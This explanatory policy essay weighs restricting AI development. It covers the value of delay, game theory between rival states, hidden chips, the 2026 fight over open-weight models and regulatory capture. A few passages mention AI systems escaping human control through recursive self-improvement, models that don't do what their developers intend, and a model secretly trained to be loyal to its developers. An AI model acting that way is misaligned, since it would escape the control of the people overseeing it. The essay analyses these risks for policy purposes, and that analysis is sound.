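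Opponents of restriction get their best evidence from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into software to see what breaks, have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders got more out of these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems, and the tools became a routine part of making software safer. Something similar may work for biology, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information from a model. Governments can make the materials, equipment and skill harder to get without restricting AI.

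The history is less comforting than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that early computer viruses and worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society could recover from those attacks, but it is harder to learn by trial and error from one that kills a million people. The comparison with fuzzers is also about finding flaws, while the Firefox test involved turning known flaws into working attacks. Defenders' better access to the code matters less for that task because the fix is public.

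It is uncertain whether restriction draws effort away from resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it could, because a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and voters may enjoy seeing those companies bear the cost, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. But they also say that the US government is bad at this kind of ordinary policymaking, so it might neglect resilience even if nobody proposed restrictions. They have since founded an organization to work on the problem with Rishi Bommasani, another AI policy researcher. Its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), calls for a "broad portfolio of defenses" and describes resilience as the most neglected part. Toner's recommendations on misuse, and those of Bernardi and colleagues, are similar, differing mainly in how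 much restriction they include.

### What delay is worth if one superintelligence is enough

Toner says her argument applies only to misuse. People have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that society could adapt to such machines. The premise that a restriction must be complete is strongest when applied to them. MIRI, whose draft treaty would halt work on superintelligence, says that a single careless project outside the agreement could negate the caution of every country inside it.

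A project that escaped the restriction would cancel its effect only once the project succeeded. Grace argues that the time before then is valuable, because a year's delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them needs to be spent usefully for the delay to help. Safety researchers could learn more, hostile governments could change, and the public could change its mind, as it did about Covid within weeks in early 2020.

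How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. Suppose researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a reliable way to control superintelligence. Ten years of delay then give them about a 40 percent chance of success. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, because the problem is too hard or nobody is working on it, ten years give them only 1 percent. Yudkowsky is pessimistic in this second way. In a passage Grace quotes, he imagines DeepMind and Anthropic both holding back, and Facebook's AI lab destroying the world about a year later.

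Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, is more optimistic about delay. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), he argues that even limited or temporary success can make a significant difference. He adds that opposing all restraint, while admitting that survival might require it, is in effect a plan to die if it does. But he points out that the time may be hard to use well, because some safety research needs advanced models to study, and AI may end up doing much of the research itself. A ban on all new models is simpler to enforce than one that allows this work, but it might gain ten years in which researchers have only old models to experiment on.

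Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended the US-China plan, proposes a fallback in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) in case the world can't agree on a pause. The companies that take the danger seriously would pause together for as long as they stayed ahead of everyone else. They would use that time to make their most advanced AI safe, then release it just before a less careful rival caught up. The plan doesn't need the rival's cooperation, so a developer that escapes the restriction would determine how long the pause could last but wouldn't defeat the plan. A two-month lead would give the companies two months for the hardest part of the work.

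The plan also requires the careful companies to be ahead. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan amounts to the openly nationalist argument that "we" are the good side, so we should build dangerous AI as fast as possible to win the race. Companies can't build a lead without racing, and racing shortens the time left for everyone.

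If the leading labs built safe models first, a later escape would matter less. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the closed models were safe and the open ones weren't, the closed models would have about six months to warn people about the threat and prepare, and would probably keep the advantage afterward. On this view, the first superintelligence matters most, and containment has to last only until somebody builds a safe one. MIRI doesn't expect anyone to build one in time.

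### Would it be enough to stop the largest labs?

Someone who fears the first superintelligence more than misuse might start by restricting the few companies closest to building it. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post, danielms (2026) takes this position and discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The post's concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems until nobody can contain them. According to danielms, current open models can't do this because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work independently for long enough, and labs behind the frontier lack the compute for such research. So danielms wants governments to stop frontier development but sees no need to ban open models or data centers.

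METR's findings at Anthropic support part of this, since the clearest evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from a frontier lab's own models. The proposal would also slow the development of open models, because their developers would have no new frontier models to learn from. It wouldn't limit the hacking abilities of models already online, but danielms doesn't offer it as a solution to misuse.

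The word "immediate" in the title is important. MIRI objects that if only the leading country halts, the developer in second place catches up and then carries on, and the same objection applies here. Followers are months behind, so a law that stopped only the American labs would remove the most dangerous projects for perhaps a year. That could be enough time to negotiate with China if both governments were willing, but not to solve a research problem that may take decades. The proposal also assumes that self-improvement needs a lot of compute. If Byrnes is right about a simple learning algorithm that runs on a gaming card, the danger might start outside the largest labs.

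### Countries that stay outside

If one state escapes a restriction, the effect depends on how the others respond. Grace and Carlsmith both argue that the AI race may not be the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith imagines two countries. Each has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and thinks the chance would be 60 percent if its rival did. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent.

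Suppose a country values a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 80, a future its rival leads at 60 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives the country's average result.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go slowly | 72 | 24 |
| Rush | 50 | 37 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. With these numbers, going slowly is better as long as the chance that the rival is secretly rushing is below about 63 percent. An agreement between the two could therefore hold even if each side had considerable doubt about the other, and inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation.

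The result changes if the countries think AI is fairly safe. With extinction risks of 5, 6 and 1 percent instead of 50, 60 and 10, a country that rushes gets a payoff of 95 if its rival goes slowly and about 76 if its rival rushes, while a country that goes slowly gets 79 and 56. Each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement would need inspections and penalties strong enough to change the payoffs. Carlsmith also warns that some leaders may not believe in the danger and would rush whatever anyone else did.

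MIRI proposes denying such leaders the means to develop advanced AI. A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands would control nearly every step in making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits. Countries outside the coalition would get no new chips, and their old ones would gradually break or become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of AI services from those countries. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes. The draft treaty's penalties, from sanctions to the use of force, would apply to outsiders too.

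MIRI acknowledges several weaknesses. A few experts who moved abroad could help an outside project enormously. Small countries might stay out to avoid the cost of monitoring, and members might hide forbidden work in places without inspectors. A member that doubted the coalition could stop an outsider might leave and join the race.

Chips that governments fail to find are a further problem. Even if governments found 98.5 percent of all AI chips, as the designers of the plan that Alexander defends expect, they would miss about 240,000 of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. In a hundred days at 40 percent of top speed, those chips could perform about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than xAI used to train Grok 4. But they would be hard to hide in one place, because the chips alone would draw roughly 170 megawatts. If they stayed scattered among many owners, each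 owner would have far less computing power.

Hidden chips would still become more useful over time. If a tenth of them failed each year while methods improved threefold, the remaining chips could do 2.7 times as much useful training each year as the year before. Carlsmith considers this one of the main barriers to restraint. MIRI replies that a country with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if the coalition stops publication and keeps its own discoveries secret, but much less so if the country can read everyone else's papers.

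MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat countries that defy such a regime. Sanctions hurt North Korea badly, but it still built nuclear weapons. The world has lived with one more nuclear state, but MIRI thinks it wouldn't survive one uncontrolled superintelligence. The coalition would therefore have to do better than the nuclear regime and act before an outsider succeeded. Iran is the closer precedent, because foreign governments have repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear program.

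### Where the views part

Most of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about facts, such as whether a single AI project could ever take away everyone else's choices. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and without that picture there is little reason to demand complete containment. They expect the slow pace of human organizations to limit how fast AI changes society. But they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, so that expectation supports their view of jobs and economic growth better than their view of misuse.

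A restriction's usefulness also depends on whether defenders who are some months ahead can protect everyone else. If they can, keeping other developers that far behind helps a lot against hacking and possibly even against superintelligence. The answer probably varies by field. Browser makers can send an update to a billion people in days, but vaccinating that many people takes much longer.

People also disagree about whether the work that a delay is meant to allow can be finished before dangerous AI becomes cheap to build. Someone who expects costs to fall threefold a year and safety research to take a decade has reason to support MIRI's limits on research as well as on chips. Someone who expects costs to fall twentyfold a year, and sees no way to slow that, should put most of the effort into resilience. Researchers can measure how fast costs are falling, though their estimates vary widely.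 Nobody has a comparable measure of progress toward controlling a superintelligence, so estimates of how long that will take rest mostly on judgment.

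## Who would gain and lose if AI were confined to a few labs?

People who agree about the danger may still disagree about restriction, because some of them would lose much more from it than others. A restriction that has to last for years needs steady support from the companies and governments that could undermine it. Their gains and losses depend on whether the rules stop everyone at the same level of capability or let a few approved labs continue. The table gives rough judgments.

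| | Only a few approved labs may build frontier AI | Nobody may go beyond a fixed level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved labs | fewer rivals, but closer government control | lose their lead and much of the growth their investors expect |
| Follower labs and start-ups | lose the chance to catch up | can still reach the limit |
| Chip and cloud companies | fewer customers, with more bargaining power | fewer sales for training, but still many for inference |
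| Independent researchers | need a lab's permission to study the best models | can study anything below the limit that its developer shares |
| Countries without frontier labs | depend on foreign suppliers | give up little |
| China | loses if the approved labs are mostly American | gets equal treatment, if it trusts the inspections |

Having few developers makes safety rules easier to enforce. Inspectors have fewer companies to watch, thieves have fewer places to steal a model from, and a lab with no rival close behind can spend longer on testing. But it also gives those labs, and whoever controls them, a great deal of power.

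### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects in the extreme case, where Western countries merge all their work on AGI into a single project. The paper leans towards the view that this would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but the conclusion is very uncertain.

A merged project would have no Western competitor, though its own teams might still race each other. Regulation might also restrain a race among several companies. Competition has some safety benefits, because labs look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Combining all the West's chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects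 in response, and a US government that had set up a national project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

It is also uncertain whether merging labs would improve security. If each of four labs had a 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 19 percent. Merging the labs would help only if the new project's risk were lower than that. The project would have more money and could use the government's best security, but it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. Forethought researchers therefore expect a merger to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China.

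Their main worry is that a single project would have too much power. With no competitor, it could keep its best AI for itself instead of selling it. There would be no rival lab with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to its developers. The project would also work closely with the US government, so neither would be much of a check on the other. At worst, a small group could seize permanent control of the country. A charter could require the project to let other companies sell access to its models, but the authors ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring it.

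Most proposals for restriction would leave several labs in business, which weakens this objection. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers could still use OpenAI's. However, labs that agreed to slow down together would act more like a single project, at least in deciding how fast to advance.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 started a political fight over who may offer strong models. American companies were increasingly using Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, and K3 was close to the best American ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that US officials had considered four measures against such models the year before:

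- adding Chinese labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a license;
- publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models;
- letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- restricting the models under rules meant to protect supply chains.

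Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation killed all four. After K3 came out, others in the administration began pushing for a ban again.

Nvidia answered on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after people noticed they were missing. By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

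The signatories acknowledge that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that open weights keep prices down, let customers adapt a model and run it on their own machines, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to help start-ups and researchers get compute, and to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone does it unlawfully.

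Many signatories have a financial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies can host open models without paying a developer. Even so, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June supports the signatories' argument about single points of failure. The claim about defenders is harder to generalize, because the evidence from hacking doesn't apply to biology.

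Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Such a government could keep its model secret, so this risk doesn't depend on whether other models are open. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't do what their developers intend. He thinks that open weights may increase those risks, but that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wrote that a ban would "protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal".

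Anthropic wants three other things:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which Amodei says lets Chinese labs get within months of the frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Amodei praises proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

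Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims about safety. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. With a capable enough model, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

An article on the technology policy blog Techdirt (2026) argued that a crackdown on distillation "only serves to kneecap cheaper competition" if tests can catch dangerous abilities regardless of how a model got them.

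This objection doesn't address Amodei's main fear, because American tests wouldn't cover a model that China kept to itself. But whatever the crackdown's purpose, it would also protect Anthropic's business.

Techdirt also objects that mandatory tests can turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage. Exempting start-ups and universities would partly address this. But a funded start-up with a strong open model would still have to take the tests, and might find them harder to pass because it couldn't promise to monitor its users.

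So far, supporters of open weights have mostly won. In late July the administration defended ordinary distillation but threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's unpublished testing framework explicitly exempts open models once developers have released them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government hadn't put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile added technical safeguards to make its models harder to copy.

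### Do the large labs want to shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit it. Even sensible safety rules can help large companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If testing a model costs $10 million, that is 10 percent of the funds of a start-up that has raised $100 million, but only 0.02 percent of the yearly revenue of a lab that brings in $50 billion.

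The investor Marc Andreessen made the most dramatic version of the charge on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2024, when he described meetings that spring in which Biden administration officials laid out their plans for AI. In Grabien's transcript of the exchange, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he says they wanted a few large companies under complete government control and told him "don't even start startups". TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that the meetings played a key role in his decision to endorse Trump.

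OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed this account. According to TechCrunch, he said he had met with the administration and other companies but had never heard a plan to let only a few companies build AI. His denial doesn't settle the matter, because he may not have attended the same meetings and his company would clearly have benefited from such a plan. The administration's public measures were much milder than what Andreessen described. Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests, but didn't require a license. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

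In July 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, accused the closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. If true, that would be strong evidence of regulatory capture, but the source didn't name the labs, and Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban.

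The labs' public endorsements are mixed evidence of whether they want regulation that burdens rivals. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports of the results, and penalties for companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI's choice looks more like an ordinary preference for light regulation than an attempt to burden rivals. The bill Anthropic endorsed would have imposed costs on Anthropic itself, though it could still have gained if smaller competitors had to pay them too.

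The state laws already in force put their heavier duties only on companies with large revenues, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups. Both labs also objected in June 2026 when the government controlled the release of their models, but they could still welcome restrictions on their competitors' models.

The evidence for self-interest is stronger when a measure has no downside for the lab. Stopping distillation protects the frontier labs' lead, as did Anthropic's secret limits on helping people develop rival models. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic then said it would make the safeguards visible, though it may have kept the limits.

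The labs have also asked Congress for an exemption from antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. They might need one to agree to slow frontier development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Both sides have a point, because an exemption that let labs jointly delay a dangerous model could also let them delay a cheaper one.

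### What outsiders might get in return

A restriction would meet less resistance if the people it shut out got something for accepting it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an antitrust safe harbor that would let labs cooperate on safety and protect their models from theft and distillation. In return, the labs would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

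The institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because they can't plan around unpredictable American releases. Scheduled releases would give start-ups and universities a reliable supply of models without letting them build at the frontier. They would not keep AI below a fixed level, though, because each release would raise the level small teams could reach. The trade also depends on labs wanting the safe harbor enough to release their models in exchange.

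Konwinski wants outsiders to be able to do frontier research. He takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to a "permissioned frontier" where a few companies decide who may work on the best AI and which ideas they may pursue. He compares AI to the early internet, which might have become a closed system run by telephone and computer companies. Instead, Vint Cerf helped design protocols that let any network connect to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it.

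Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and charitable funding, frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. The commons would have a smaller budget than the largest labs, but he thinks limited resources might lead its researchers to designs and safety methods that the labs overlook. He also argues that safety comes from error correction, as in medicine and aviation, so more good researchers should be able to look for mistakes.

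His plan is more compatible with restriction than it sounds. A commons would need a large computing cluster, which a government could inspect as easily as a company's. Publication would be harder to reconcile with restriction, because an open project that shared its training methods would help every lab trying to catch up as well as safety researchers.

### Support in Washington

American voters seem receptive to some kind of AI regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll after the November 2026 elections, more than half said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, but their leaders haven't even agreed on whether to set up a special committee on AI. Legislators also can't tell from worry about data centers whether voters would prefer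 a few closely regulated labs or more competition.

Chip controls have clearer support, but Nvidia is a powerful opponent. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so if most of the chips were H200s, they would have provided almost as much computing power as Meta's AI lab was using in December 2025.

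Members of both parties criticized these approvals and pushed for stricter controls in the annual defense bill. Nvidia still has influence in the White House. Huang resigned in November after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-center company that US authorities are investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after pressure from President Trump and Vice President Vance. Any restriction that relies on chips would have to survive lobbying by Nvidia, which would lose sales.

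### Countries without frontier labs

If AI were confined to a few labs, most countries would depend on a few foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. That dependence can be risky. In June, the US government issued an order against Anthropic's models that made no exception for allies, so a hospital in an allied country could have suddenly lost its software. The hospital could keep using an open-weight model on its own servers whatever the US or Chinese government decided.

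Access to hardware can also change quickly. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that on November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote use of American chips. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify the end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licenses because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. Those five countries therefore have reason to want several suppliers.

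Countries without a frontier lab could still support a limit on AI development that applied to everyone, because they would give up little and avoid a danger they couldn't control. But if a few foreign labs were allowed to continue, these countries would have to trust them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and MIRI's draft both offer such countries access to technology in return, but after June other governments may want stronger guarantees than an American promise.

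### China's interests

China would give up more than other follower countries because its companies lead in open weights. Most of the capable open-weight models available are Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Publishing weights helps Moonshot and Alibaba win foreign users, who can run the models on American or European servers when the labs don't have enough chips to serve them. A ban on open weights would remove one of these labs' best ways to compete.

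The Chinese government's interests differ in part from those of Chinese companies. In July, it reportedly considered limiting exports of Chinese AI, perhaps to keep valuable technology at home. It also has its own reasons to fear models that help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. For this reason, Amodei thinks limited cooperation on AI and biological weapons may be possible. He also says safety tests would have to be global to work.

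But he also wants to deny China the chips it needs to catch up, so Chinese officials could easily conclude that the tests were another way to keep their country behind. When reports of an American ban appeared in July, the state newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese experts who blamed American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). The newspaper is obviously biased, but an agreement that let only today's frontier labs continue would confirm Chinese suspicions, since nearly all of those labs are American. China has more reason to accept an equal limit on both countries. American labs would then have to give up their lead, and the US government would have to believe that China was really stopping too.
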